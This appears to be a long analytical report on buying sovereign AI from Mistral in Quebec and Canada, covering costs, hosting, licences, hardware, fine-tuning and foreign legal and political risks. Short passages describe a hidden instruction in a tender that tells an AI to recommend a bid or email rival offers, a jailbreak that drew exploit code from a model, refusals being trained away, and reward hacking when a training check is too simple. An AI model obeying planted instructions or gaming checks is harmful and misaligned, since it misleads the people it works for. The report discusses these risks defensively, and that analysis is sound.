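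Suppose that calls take 7 minutes 45 seconds with the assistant, 75 seconds less than without it. Over 400,000 calls a year, that saves about 8,300 hours. Suppose also that the agency has experts listen to a sample of calls, and they find wrong information in 4% of those without the assistant and 6% of those with it. At that rate, the assistant would cause 8,000 additional wrong answers a year. If each takes half an hour of staff time to correct, the agency loses 4,000 of the hours it saved. At $45 an hour, the remaining 4,300 hours are worth about $195,000, which has to pay for the hardware, the software and Mistral's engineers.

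Even this calculation leaves out the parent who is wrongly told that she isn't eligible and never applies. No call-centre statistic will include her, so the agency has to look for such cases in its sample of calls.

It also needs a large enough sample. With 500 calls in each group, error rates of 4% and 6% mean 20 wrong answers against 30, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 calls in each group, the gap would be 80 against 120, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Call times are much easier to measure because the phone system records every one, so the agency risks knowing precisely how much time it saved while only guessing at the change in accuracy.

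The agency should assess French and English calls separately, and difficult questions separately from routine ones, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one group. It should also record the assistant's response times, because slowness was a problem in the earlier pilot. After three months, when the novelty has worn off and employees may trust the assistant too much, the agency should see whether they still check doubtful answers in the manual.

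A full contract would make sense only after this, when the agency would know what terms it needs. These would cover who owns the fine-tuned weights and the test questions, how much notice the agency gets before a model changes, and what help Mistral must give if the agency moves to another supplier. Many governments in a hurry skip some of these steps, but they would have a hard time showing later that the assistant had been worth the money.

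### After the October election

Janiewicz told Hemmadi in September that the applications, still unnamed, were almost settled. If she was right, the two sides had nearly reached the point in the example where a use has been chosen but most of the work remains. Her statement was also soon out of date, because four days after Hemmadi published it on 1 October, Quebec voted out the government that had signed the agreement.

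The Parti Québécois, which wants Quebec to become an independent country, won 59 seats, five short of a majority, according to a Global News report on the incoming cabinet. CIME's *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026) reported that the new premier, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, made Nguyen minister delegate for AI and digital affairs on 21 October. She had just won her first seat, and Plamondon had praised her knowledge of AI during the campaign, so she may take more interest in the technical details than a minister given the file by chance.

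The new government then dismantled the digital ministry as part of a wider reorganization, Boudreau reported on 2 November in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* (2026). The ministry, created in 2022, had more than 2,000 employees. They and Nguyen now answer to Alain Therrien, the president of the Treasury Board, according to 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier ?* (2026). The changes took effect immediately but still require an amendment to the law, which the minority government needs another party's votes to pass. Gilles Bélanger, a former digital minister, criticized the decision and expects the government to use it to cut jobs.

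The reorganization may disrupt Mistral less than it appears to, because Duranceau was already both president of the Treasury Board and digital minister. If Kelly and his colleagues keep their jobs, Mistral will deal with many of the same officials. The Treasury Board also oversees public spending, so having the AI staff there could make it easier to fund a promising project or to stop one whose savings look doubtful. In the short run, though, reorganizing 2,000 people usually causes delays.

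The party's campaign promises give only a rough idea of its policy. *Élection québécoise 2026*, a comparison of the parties' digital platforms by the Quebec cybersecurity group Hackfest, found that only the Parti Québécois promised a dedicated cyberdefence agency and more resources for the Commission d'accès à l'information, the province's privacy regulator. A better-funded regulator could more closely examine assessments like the one in the example. Québec solidaire, a left-wing party, went further on data and wanted Quebecers' personal information stored in the province. Such a rule would suit a supplier that installs its models on the customer's own machines.

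The new government's view of sovereignty might also change the competition between Mistral and Cohere. Duranceau counted Cohere's Canadian nationality in its favour, and a party that wants Quebec to leave Canada may value that less. But a French supplier doesn't make Quebec any more self-sufficient than a Toronto one.

By early December 2026, Quebec had not announced a contract with Mistral or named any applications. Since the agreement is non-binding, Nguyen can let it lapse without paying anything. She will still have to decide fairly soon what she wants from AI suppliers, because the strategy she inherited expires this year.

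## What does a customer get when it buys sovereign AI from Mistral?

Anyone can download many of Mistral's models for free, so a ministry or bank that signs a contract is mostly paying for software, custom training, processors and people. It can buy all of these or only one. How much control it has depends on what it buys and whose machines the model runs on.

### The product range

The models come in several sizes, from ones that fit on a desktop computer to Mistral Large 4. Mistral says on its website that customers can use them as they are or adapt them, and it sells three main products for this.

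Programmers use Studio to build an application on top of a model, connect it to the organisation's data and check how well it works. Mistral's connectors link a model to systems such as a customer database, a code repository or an inbox. In May 2026, Mistral added custom connectors and a way to make an agent wait for a person's approval before it acts (*Connect the dots*, 2026). A benefits agency's assistant could then prepare a change of address, but an employee would have to confirm it. Mistral's *More control over connectors* states that a connector should respect both the permissions in the original system and the limits administrators set in Studio. Otherwise, a clerk could use the assistant to read files she isn't allowed to open.

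Forge lets customers train custom models in the same environment Mistral used to train Large 4. Mistral's *Custom model training* counts more than 100 custom models in production, but doesn't separate lightly adjusted models from those that Mistral and a customer built from scratch, which take far more work.

Vibe is a ready-made agent for employees. According to Mistral's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), it goes through a user's inbox and calendar, does research, drafts documents, and carries out programming tasks from the initial request to the finished code change. A customer could start using it within days, whereas building an application in Studio is a software project.

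Mistral also rents out computing capacity. As of May, it planned to open a 10-megawatt data centre for inference at Les Ulis, near Paris, in the third quarter of 2026. Finally, Mistral sells the time of the embedded engineers described earlier.

The only open parts of Mistral's offering are some of its models. Studio, Forge and the hosted version of Vibe are proprietary, and customers use them under contract. A ministry that stopped paying could keep running its downloaded model but might have to rebuild the connectors, permissions and logs with other software. Even the open models are only partly open. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, which covers Large 4's predecessor, records published weights but no information on the training data.

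### One confidential document in three places

Suppose a ministry has a 40-page evaluation of the bids for a hospital contract, which would be useful to any bidder. A civil servant asks an assistant what is wrong with the lowest bid. The assistant's software checks that she is allowed to open the file, extracts the text, and sends the relevant pages to the model with her question. The processors hold those pages in memory while the model writes its answer. The system usually saves the question and answer in a log. Parts of the evaluation may then be in the original file store, a search index, the processors' memory and the log. The log is easy to overlook and may have weaker access controls than the original file.

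The three places where Mistral offers to run its models give different people power over the document and the model.

| | Customer's own hardware | Customer's private cloud account | Mistral's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the document | The customer's administrators, and any Mistral engineer they let in | The same people, and potentially the cloud company | The customer's administrators, and Mistral staff who run or debug the service |
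| Who can change the model | The customer | The customer | Mistral |
| Who can stop the service | The customer | The customer or the cloud company | Mistral |
| What the customer pays for | Machines, electricity and staff | Rented machines and staff | Each use, or reserved capacity |

When the ministry uses its own hardware, the main risks are its own mistakes, such as giving an administrator too much access or leaving a server unpatched. If it also installs Studio, the contract needs to specify whether the software sends usage data to Mistral and whether it keeps working after the contract ends. Otherwise the ministry could lose the application even though it owns the hardware and the weights.

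In a private cloud, encryption protects the evaluation in storage, but the processors normally have to work on readable text. Some newer processors can shield their memory from the cloud company's staff, which reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. If the cloud company closed the account, the ministry could restart the same model elsewhere, provided it had kept a copy of the weights outside that cloud and could find enough available processors.

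On Mistral's cloud, where the standard service runs in the European Union, the ministry relies on Mistral's promises. The *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, quotes terms that let Mistral use customer data to maintain its products, including "debugging, assessing, reviewing and correcting" their performance. The terms exclude training, except in specified cases. A large customer can probably negotiate stricter terms, but Mistral would still be technically able to read the text. Reserving dedicated processors gives the ministry steadier performance, but Mistral still operates them.

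Customers of the hosted service also have to follow Mistral's timetable. Mistral released Large 3 on 2 December 2025 (Mistral, 2025) and marked it as deprecated on 31 October 2026, telling developers to use Large 4 for new work. A customer who had spent six months testing Large 3 then had reason to start again, even though deprecation doesn't switch a model off. A customer with the downloaded weights could ignore the notice. Smaller changes can also cause work. When Mistral released the final version of Large 4, it replaced the option to turn reasoning off with a "low" reasoning mode.

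Other companies also run Mistral's products. Outscale's *AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise* offers an earlier version of Studio and Mistral's chat product on a French cloud with SecNumCloud, a French government security qualification. Microsoft and Nvidia offer Large 4. The customer then has to ask the same questions about the host, since the choice of model doesn't determine who can read the document.

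### Large 4: a trillion weights, 49 billion at a time

Large 4 is the model most likely to appeal to a customer who wants Mistral's best. It reads text and images and can take in up to a million tokens (words or fragments of words) at once, which is roughly 2,000 pages at about 500 tokens a page. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks between the October preview and the release of its weights, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

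A design called a mixture of experts lets Large 4 use only a small part of its 1.05 trillion weights for each token. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the weights in each layer. In a mixture of experts, much of each layer is divided into blocks of weights called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that Large 4's router picks 4 of 128 experts, and that every token also goes through one shared expert. The name "expert" is a little misleading, because nobody assigns the blocks subjects such as law or French. The division of work among them emerges in training and often makes little sense to people.

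The published numbers are enough to estimate how the weights are divided. CodeReport Global's *Mistral Large 4 Setup* (2026) explains that some sources give 52 billion active weights instead of 49 billion because they count the parts that turn text into numbers and back. If the router uses 4 of every 128 experts, each token uses one thirty-second of the expert weights. A model with about 1,030 billion weights in the experts and 20 billion elsewhere would match the 52 billion figure, since each token would use about 32 billion expert weights plus the other 20 billion.

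Large 4 therefore needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion weights, but can store much more knowledge. This makes it fast and fairly cheap to run for a model of its size. The server still has to keep all the experts in memory, because the router may pick a different four for the next token. If the choices were spread evenly, an answer of 100 tokens would use about 96% of the experts in each layer.

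### What the licence allows

The weights come under the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), customers may use, change, retrain and pass on the model, commercially or not. However, companies that sell "model as a service", where outsiders reach the model through a hosted connection and have substantial control over its inputs, need a separate licence from Mistral for commercial use.

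A Montreal bank can therefore run Large 4 for its own employees without asking Mistral. A software company can build it into a program that checks contracts, as long as its clients can't use the model freely for other things. A Canadian cloud company that wants to sell access to Large 4 needs Mistral's permission. The rule is unclear for products with an open chat box, because the licence doesn't define how much control clients may have over the model. Cornelißen advises developers to ask Mistral first.

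A buyer that wants a Canadian company to host Large 4 can rent servers from any company and run the model itself. But Mistral decides which hosting companies may run the model as a service.

The terms also differ between models. Mistral (2025) released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such exception. Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) excludes any company whose group has more than $20 million in monthly revenue. That would rule out every large Canadian bank unless it negotiated other terms. A customer needs to read the licence for each model it plans to use, because later models may have stricter terms.

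### How much hardware Large 4 needs

A trillion weights take up the terabyte mentioned earlier, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), at one byte (8 bits) each, and 500 GB at 4 bits each. The 8-bit file is 1,060 GB because the model has slightly more than a trillion weights. The 4-bit file is 610 GB because Mistral compresses only the experts to 4 bits and the format needs extra numbers for scaling. The file sizes come from Digital Matters' *Self-Hosting Mistral Large 4* (2026).

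A common AI server has eight Nvidia H200 processors with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. The 8-bit model would leave only 68 GB of that for the text the server is working on. The server stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them each time it adds a word. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of each document and the number of people using the model.

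Suppose each token takes up 50 kilobytes, an invented but plausible figure. A 300-page document of 150,000 tokens would then need 7.5 GB. If 16 employees each asked about a different document of that length, they would need 120 GB, far more than the server has left. In practice the server has even less, because the load is about 137 GB per processor, according to the setup guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. That leaves less than 4 GB on each processor, so in the guide the 8-bit version runs on two of these servers, with 16 processors in total.

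Newer servers have more memory. One with eight Nvidia B200 processors has 1,440 GB and can run the 4-bit version, while one with eight B300s has about 2,100 GB and can run the 8-bit version by itself. Even then, according to CodeReport Global, an official setup for the 4-bit version limits customers to 16 requests at a time and about 131,000 tokens per request, although the model can handle a million.

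Compression to 4 bits can also reduce quality. Mistral reports no loss of accuracy on the tests it ran for Large 4, but vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* guide noted that the previous model's 4-bit version got worse on texts longer than 64,000 tokens. A ministry with long files should test both versions on them before choosing a server.

The ministry would almost certainly not save money by running Large 4 itself. Mistral charges 70 US cents per million tokens that a customer sends to the model and $2.10 per million that the model generates. Digital Matters calculated that a rented server with eight processors would have to generate about 17,000 tokens per second continuously to match that price. This implies a rent of around $129 an hour, or more than $1.1 million a year.

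If each of the benefits agency's 400,000 calls a year led to one question, with 5,000 tokens of rules going in and 1,000 tokens coming out, Mistral would charge about half a cent per call, or $2,240 a year, to use the model through its hosted API. The rented server would cost around 500 times as much and sit idle most of the time. Sharing it among 20 agencies would reduce the cost to about $56,000 each, which is easier to justify if the files are sensitive. These figures exclude staff, who would probably cost more than the API in every case.

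A smaller model needs much less hardware. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion weights and uses 6 billion of them per token, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*. The weights take up about 119 GB at 8 bits each, or 60 GB at 4 bits. In its setup instructions, Mistral runs the model on two processors and allows up to 128 requests at a time, each up to about 262,000 tokens long. That is a quarter of the processors in the Large 4 example, with eight times as many requests and twice the maximum length. Mistral's smallest models, the Ministral series, have 3, 8 or 14 billion weights and can run on some PCs.

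Small models know less and make more mistakes on difficult problems. But an assistant that finds a rule in a manual and explains it may not need a model with a trillion weights. If Small 4 answers 95% of the agency's test questions correctly and Large 4 answers 96%, the agency would be better off choosing Small 4 and spending the savings on a cleaner manual. For many Canadian customers, a small model on their own hardware is probably the most realistic form of sovereign AI that Mistral offers.

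### Adapting a model to the customer's work

A downloaded model has not been trained on a ministry's files. The usual ways to fix this are to give it the relevant documents with each question, fine-tune it on examples, or pretrain it further on a large body of text. These methods differ widely in cost and solve different problems.

#### Retrieval

Retrieval leaves the model unchanged. The software converts each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. Heise's *Agents API* describes how Mistral's own version can draw on a document library in Mistral's cloud. A customer that wants to keep its documents in-house therefore has to host the library in-house too.

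At Mistral's prices, sending 5,000 tokens of rules with each of the agency's 400,000 questions a year costs $1,400. Large 4 can take in 2,000 pages, so the agency could instead skip the search and send its whole manual every time. For an 800-page manual, this would cost $112,000 a year, or about $11,000 at the lower price Mistral charges for text it has recently processed. Preparing the documents accounts for most of the total cost, especially if the archive is full of bad scans and outdated copies.

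Retrieval works well for facts that change. When the agency raises a benefit in January, it replaces one page and the next answer can be correct. The software can also show the employee where the answer came from and leave out documents she isn't allowed to see. Retrieval fails when the search finds the wrong passage. If the archive contains both the old and the new rule, the model may explain the old one as if it were current. Retrieval is also bad at questions about a whole collection, such as how many bidders missed a deadline in the past five years. The search might return ten passages when the answer depends on 300 files.

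#### Fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model by training a small set of additional weights and leaving the original ones unchanged, which takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. The examples of good answers used for training are usually the expensive part. If an experienced employee needs 15 minutes to write and check each one, 2,000 examples take 500 hours, or $22,500 at $45 an hour.

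This is a good way to teach a model how to do something, such as write in the agency's style, fill in a form consistently, or recognize an old type of registry document, as in the bank example earlier. It works poorly for facts, because the model may not learn them reliably, can't cite a source for them, and will keep giving last year's benefit rate until someone retrains it. The model may also get worse at tasks that weren't among the examples.

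Training on confidential data causes a more serious problem. Retrieval software can check who is asking before it opens a file, but a model's weights have no such check. If the training examples include the bid evaluation, anyone who uses the model might be able to extract parts of it. Reddy's LACUNA experiments suggest that deleting it from the weights afterwards is difficult. Additional weights also fit only the model they were trained with, so the customer has to repeat the training when it moves from Large 3 to Large 4.

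#### Further pretraining

In further pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a large amount of the customer's ordinary text, just as it learned from other text when Mistral first trained it. This might help with a specialized vocabulary, a programming language that only one company uses, or Quebec French. A moderate amount of text for this purpose is ten billion tokens, or about 20 million pages. An energy company might have that much (TotalEnergies speaks of a century of geoscience data in its work with Mistral), but most government agencies don't.

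The computing needs are much greater too. If the agency's 2,000 examples have 1,500 tokens each and the model goes through them three times, fine-tuning processes 9 million tokens. Training on ten billion tokens takes about 1,100 times as much calculation. Training all the weights also takes far more memory than running them, because the computer has to keep track of how to adjust each one. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, or nearly 17,000 GB for Large 4. That would fill the memory of about 120 processors with 141 GB each, while Small 4 would need about 14.

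Even a successful run can teach the model errors from the text, or weaken its general abilities if the customer's documents make up too much of the training data. The model usually needs another round of fine-tuning afterwards to follow instructions properly. Few Canadian customers will have a problem that justifies all this, at least until they have tried retrieval and fine-tuning and measured what still goes wrong.

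Forge covers all these kinds of training, including full pretraining on a customer's own mixture of data, according to eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models*. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* adds that Forge includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that score well. This suits tasks whose results a computer can check, for example by running a program or adding up an invoice. If the check is too simple, the model may learn to pass it without doing the job properly.

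### Running the model without Mistral

A customer that runs Mistral's model weights on its own servers takes over work that a hosting company would otherwise do. Some of this is ordinary IT work, such as patching the servers, replacing broken parts, controlling who can log in, and deciding how long to keep the logs. If the assistant must work at night, several people have to share on-call duty.

Agents add a less familiar risk, which is that they may follow instructions hidden in the documents they read. A bidder could hide a sentence in its tender telling any AI system to recommend the bid or email the other offers to an outside address. A model can't always tell such text from a legitimate instruction. Strict permissions and human approval limit the damage, but the customer has to set them up and make sure busy employees don't approve everything without checking.

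The customer also becomes responsible for updates. Mistral noticed after the preview that Large 4 could help people attack other computer systems, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Cornelißen points out that organisations running the weights themselves get these improvements only if they install a new version, and otherwise keep safeguards they know are out of date.

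The safeguards in the weights are useful but limited. In Mistral's own tests, Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate among the open models tested. As Maier notes, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, which this figure doesn't measure. A customer might also weaken the refusals by accident while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose, so it should repeat the safety tests after every round of training.

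Monitoring is harder for a single customer than for Mistral. A company that serves thousands of organisations may see the same attack in several places and learn from it, whereas a ministry sees only its own logs. It can't send those logs to Mistral for help without giving up some of the confidentiality it bought the hardware to protect. It could remove names and other details before sharing a few examples, but its staff would first have to notice that something was wrong.

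## Does a French supplier reduce Canada's dependence on foreign AI?

Canadian buyers of foreign AI mainly fear that they could lose access to it, that a foreign court could demand their data, that a political dispute could affect their contracts, or that a sole supplier could raise its prices and change its terms. Mistral protects them well against some of these risks and hardly at all against others, depending mostly on whether they run the model themselves.

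These fears became much more concrete in June 2026. At the start of the month, Prime Minister Mark Carney warned that foreign AI platforms could be used against Canadians, according to ABC News' *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used* (2026). A week later, an order from Washington cut off access to two of the world's most capable models.

### The June 2026 shutdown

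Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It disabled them for all customers and announced this the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

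Anthropic withdrew its top models under an order that it publicly opposed, and Americans lost access too. Its other models kept working everywhere. AFP's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) misleadingly described the withdrawal as Anthropic pulling the models from foreign markets.

The order gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic, it followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including a Chinese one, and found that they could do the same. The company has an interest in playing down the danger, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, later told Congress that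 no other agencies had reviewed the order beforehand and that no such review was required.

The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The shutdown had lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Those commitments include cooperating with the government on future models. OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers in June at the government's request.

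The order's legality is doubtful. The Commerce Department used a letter that tells a single company it needs a licence to export something, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called its use for AI models unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a question counts as an export. The user sends text and gets text back without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department has said that potential access to a technology doesn't count as receiving it. The best counterargument is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but a Canadian customer couldn't have relied on a lawsuit, because Anthropic complied on the evening of the order and argued afterwards, as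 most companies would.

The shutdown probably did limited damage. The models were three days old, so few organisations could have built anything essential on them, and most could go back to an older model. Security teams that used Mythos lost more, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. For most Canadian buyers, the precedent matters more than the 18-day shutdown itself, because a future order could cover a model that a hospital has used every day for a year.

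### What downloaded weights would have protected

On the evening of 12 June, a Canadian ministry using Mistral Small 4 on its own servers to answer questions about benefits would have noticed no change. A Canadian bank whose security team used Mythos 5 to look for flaws in the bank's software would have lost access to the model overnight. The bank could not have downloaded a copy beforehand, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights.

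The bank could have kept a Mistral model as a backup. That would have helped with routine work such as reading logs or fixing simple errors, but probably not with the difficult flaws that made Mythos useful. Having a model's weights guarantees that a customer can keep using that model, which may not be the one it needs. A French backup is less useful for jobs where American models have a larger advantage.

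Publishing weights openly may also give some legal protection. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that, under American rules, giving a foreigner a model's weights is more clearly an export than answering questions. Washington could therefore stop an American company from installing a closed model in Ottawa more easily than it could justify blocking a chat service. But the same rules exempt software that is already widely available. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, a government can try to prevent further distribution but has no practical way to recall the copies.

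### Foreign legal demands for data

The best-known legal worry is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act), a 2018 US law that grew out of a dispute over emails Microsoft stored in Ireland. American investigators had a warrant for the emails, but Microsoft argued that a US warrant didn't apply to a server in Dublin. Congress passed the act before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

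Take a Montreal company that uses an American AI service and has a promise that all its data will stay in Quebec. A demand under the Act would work like this:

1. US investigators looking into a crime learn that the American supplier holds useful records, such as the company's questions to the model and the answers.
2. They ask a US judge for a warrant, which for the content of messages requires probable cause to believe that it contains evidence of the crime. Basic account details require less.
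3. They serve the warrant on the supplier in the United States. They don't have to go through a Canadian court, and the judge can forbid the supplier from telling its customer.
4. The supplier must hand over whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", whether it is stored inside or outside the United States. If an employee in Seattle can copy a file from the Quebec server, the server's location makes no difference.
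5. The supplier can object that disclosure would break another country's law. The Act creates a special procedure for this, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with Washington, as Britain and Australia have. Canada began negotiating one in 2022. Without an agreement, the supplier can still ask the judge to take Canadian law into account, but may not succeed.

Where the data is stored affects none of these steps, because the Act's reach depends on who controls the data. Quebec's privacy rules limit what a ministry may send to such a supplier, but they don't bind American courts.

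In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. The CLOUD Act is for criminal investigations and doesn't let American officials search a Canadian ministry's files for help in trade talks, although intelligence agencies have other powers. For most organisations, the risk of a demand is probably small, but they can't rule one out and might never learn that one had been made.

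Encryption doesn't solve this problem, because a hosted model normally has to work on readable text. The customer's protection therefore depends on how soon the supplier deletes that text. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. There are good safety reasons for this, but it also means a court could demand a month of data.

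#### French and European law

Personal data that customers put in Mistral's cloud is covered by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which applies to companies established in the EU even when the people whose data they handle live in Canada. Mistral therefore has to protect a Quebec resident's file much as it would a French resident's. Under the regulation, a court order for personal data from outside the EU is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.

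However, the same company must obey French and European authorities. French prosecutors can demand records from companies during an investigation. Since August 2026, EU rules on electronic evidence have also let authorities in one member country directly order a service provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. These rules closely resemble the CLOUD Act, although they may not cover every kind of AI service. French intelligence law also allows the prime minister to authorise surveillance of foreign communications without a judge's approval.

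Choosing Mistral also doesn't necessarily remove American jurisdiction. Mistral has a sizable share of its staff and business in the United States (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere and Mistral see the upside*). An American court can order a foreign company to produce data if the company does enough business in the country, and such an order might force Mistral to break either American or European law. Mistral would have better grounds to resist than Microsoft would, but it might not win.

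#### When the supplier never holds the data

If a customer runs Mistral's weights on its own machines, Mistral does not hold the customer's files and cannot hand them over, even if a court in Paris or New York orders it to. This is a much stronger protection than a contractual promise or a favourable choice of country, but it lasts only while Mistral has no access. An engineer who can log in from Paris to fix a fault, or a tool that sends copies of failed requests back to Mistral, may give the company enough control for a court to act on.

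Foreign courts can also demand data directly from the customer. In the early 1980s, American courts ordered the Bank of Nova Scotia to produce records from its branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. The bank's Miami office gave the courts jurisdiction, and the bank paid $1.8 million in fines for its delay in the Cayman case. Any Canadian bank with a business in New York is in the same position today, whichever model it uses and wherever its servers are. A provincial ministry without American operations is much harder to reach. On-premises deployment therefore protects the ministry more completely than the bank, but the bank at least knows about the demand and can fight it.

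### Political pressure

A government could also use AI as leverage. During a trade dispute, it might threaten to cut a customer off from its supplier, or quietly ask the supplier to put another country's orders last. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* connects Canada's wish for more control over AI to its trade war with the United States and the June shutdown. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, had already said in 2025 that America was "willing to turn off access to tech, based on political reasons". He was selling an alternative, but later events have lent his remark some support.

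The June order showed that the US government could stop a commercial AI service in one evening. Its stated grounds were national security, and it did not target Canada, affecting American users as much as Canadian ones. But the government may be tempted to use the same power for other reasons.

Mistral is also close to its own government. Hemmadi reported in 2025 that President Emmanuel Macron has called the heads of large French companies to urge them to buy from it. The defence ministry is a customer, and Mensch described the French presidency as "cheering us from the sidelines". Mistral has so much to gain from the state that it would find it hard to refuse a serious request. The best protection for Canadian buyers is that France has fewer quarrels with Canada and would gain little from using AI against it. Abandoning a foreign customer would also ruin Mistral's sales pitch in places such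 as Singapore, but that mainly deters Mistral itself. Anthropic also had strong commercial reasons to keep its service running in June, but it had to stop.

Pressure on a supplier could also affect what its model says, which would be harder to notice. The supplier might, for example, train the model to give its home government's view of a trade dispute. Customers can test for this by asking models from several countries the same few hundred questions and having people compare the answers. The results remain valid for downloaded weights because the model stays the same, but a supplier can alter a hosted model the day after the test. Neither arrangement gives complete assurance, because nobody can yet inspect a trillion weights and rule out a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, and Mistral doesn't publish its training data.

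### Prices and terms

Fable 5 also shows how quickly terms can change. When it returned in July, Anthropic had added a stricter filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic sent blocked requests to an older model. Customers on several subscription plans could use Fable for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, then had to buy credits. Anthropic explained these changes openly, but customers had no say in them.

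Customers of Mistral's cloud are in a similar position from day to day, as they found when Mistral told developers to move from Large 3 to Large 4. But they can leave and take the same open model with them, which should limit how much Mistral can charge. That limit may be very high. In the earlier example, renting a server for Large 4 would cost the benefits agency about 500 times as much as using Mistral's cloud, so the agency would still save money by staying even if Mistral multiplied its price by 100.

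The agency can more credibly threaten to switch if it can use a smaller model or another hosting company. Competition should keep the price of Large 3 near cost, because its licence lets anyone sell access to it. The restrictions on hosting Large 4 make the threat much weaker. The licence therefore matters a lot to a buyer worried about prices, who might reasonably prefer a slightly worse model that several companies can host.

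Open weights give the least protection against higher fees for Mistral's engineers, if only they understand the customer's system.

### American chips, clouds and investors

A critic could say that Canada gains little by replacing one foreign supplier with another, especially one that depends on the United States. The facts behind this objection are mostly right. Mistral trains and runs its models on Nvidia processors, American cloud companies sell access to them, and Nvidia and Microsoft are investors in the company. Dastin wrote in the Reuters article *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that separating Europe from American technology "would be a tall order".

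Chips are the most serious of these dependencies. The US government already restricts sales of advanced processors to some countries, and in January 2025 it published a rule that would have set limits for many more. Canada and France were both exempt, and the Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. If the US stopped sales to Canada, processors already in a Canadian server room would keep working, but the owner couldn't easily replace or add to them. A ministry that runs Small 4 on two processors could protect itself for years by buying two spares, but a company that planned to serve the whole country would have to stop growing.

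This dependence on foreign chips is a poor reason to prefer an American supplier, because its customers would depend on the same chips and on the American supplier as well. It is also little reason to prefer a Canadian supplier, since Canadian suppliers need advanced processors too. No Canadian buyer can get complete independence at present, whatever the supplier's nationality.

#### What Microsoft and Mistral agreed

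On 21 July 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent part of the computing capacity that Mistral is adding in Europe, which includes thousands of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors (Microsoft and Mistral, 2026). The companies called the deal "multibillion-dollar" but did not disclose its exact value or the amount of computing power, according to AFP's *Microsoft strikes deal for Mistral's AI computing power* (2026). Mistral wants to have 200 megawatts of capacity by 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030.

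Having Microsoft as a large, reliable customer makes it easier for Mistral to borrow money for data centres, and Mistral told AFP that the deal would speed up its financing. Several headlines said Microsoft would "fund" the expansion, but Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft was not taking a new stake. In 2024, Microsoft was the supplier, announcing that Mistral would get access to Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to develop and run models.

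The July deal also expands what Microsoft's own customers can do with Mistral's models:

- Medium 3.5, an open-weight model, and OCR 4, which processes documents, are available in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications.
- Medium 3.5 is also available in Copilot Studio, which companies use to make their own assistants.
- Customers with their own data centres can run Mistral's open models on Azure Local, Microsoft's software for machines outside its cloud, including machines with no outside connection.

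A Canadian buyer's control depends heavily on how it runs Mistral's models. If it uses Medium 3.5 through Foundry, Microsoft hosts the model, can close the account, and has to obey the CLOUD Act, so the model's French origin hardly matters. On a disconnected Azure Local system, the buyer controls the data and the machines, but it would still need to find out how long Microsoft's software keeps working without an update or a renewed licence.

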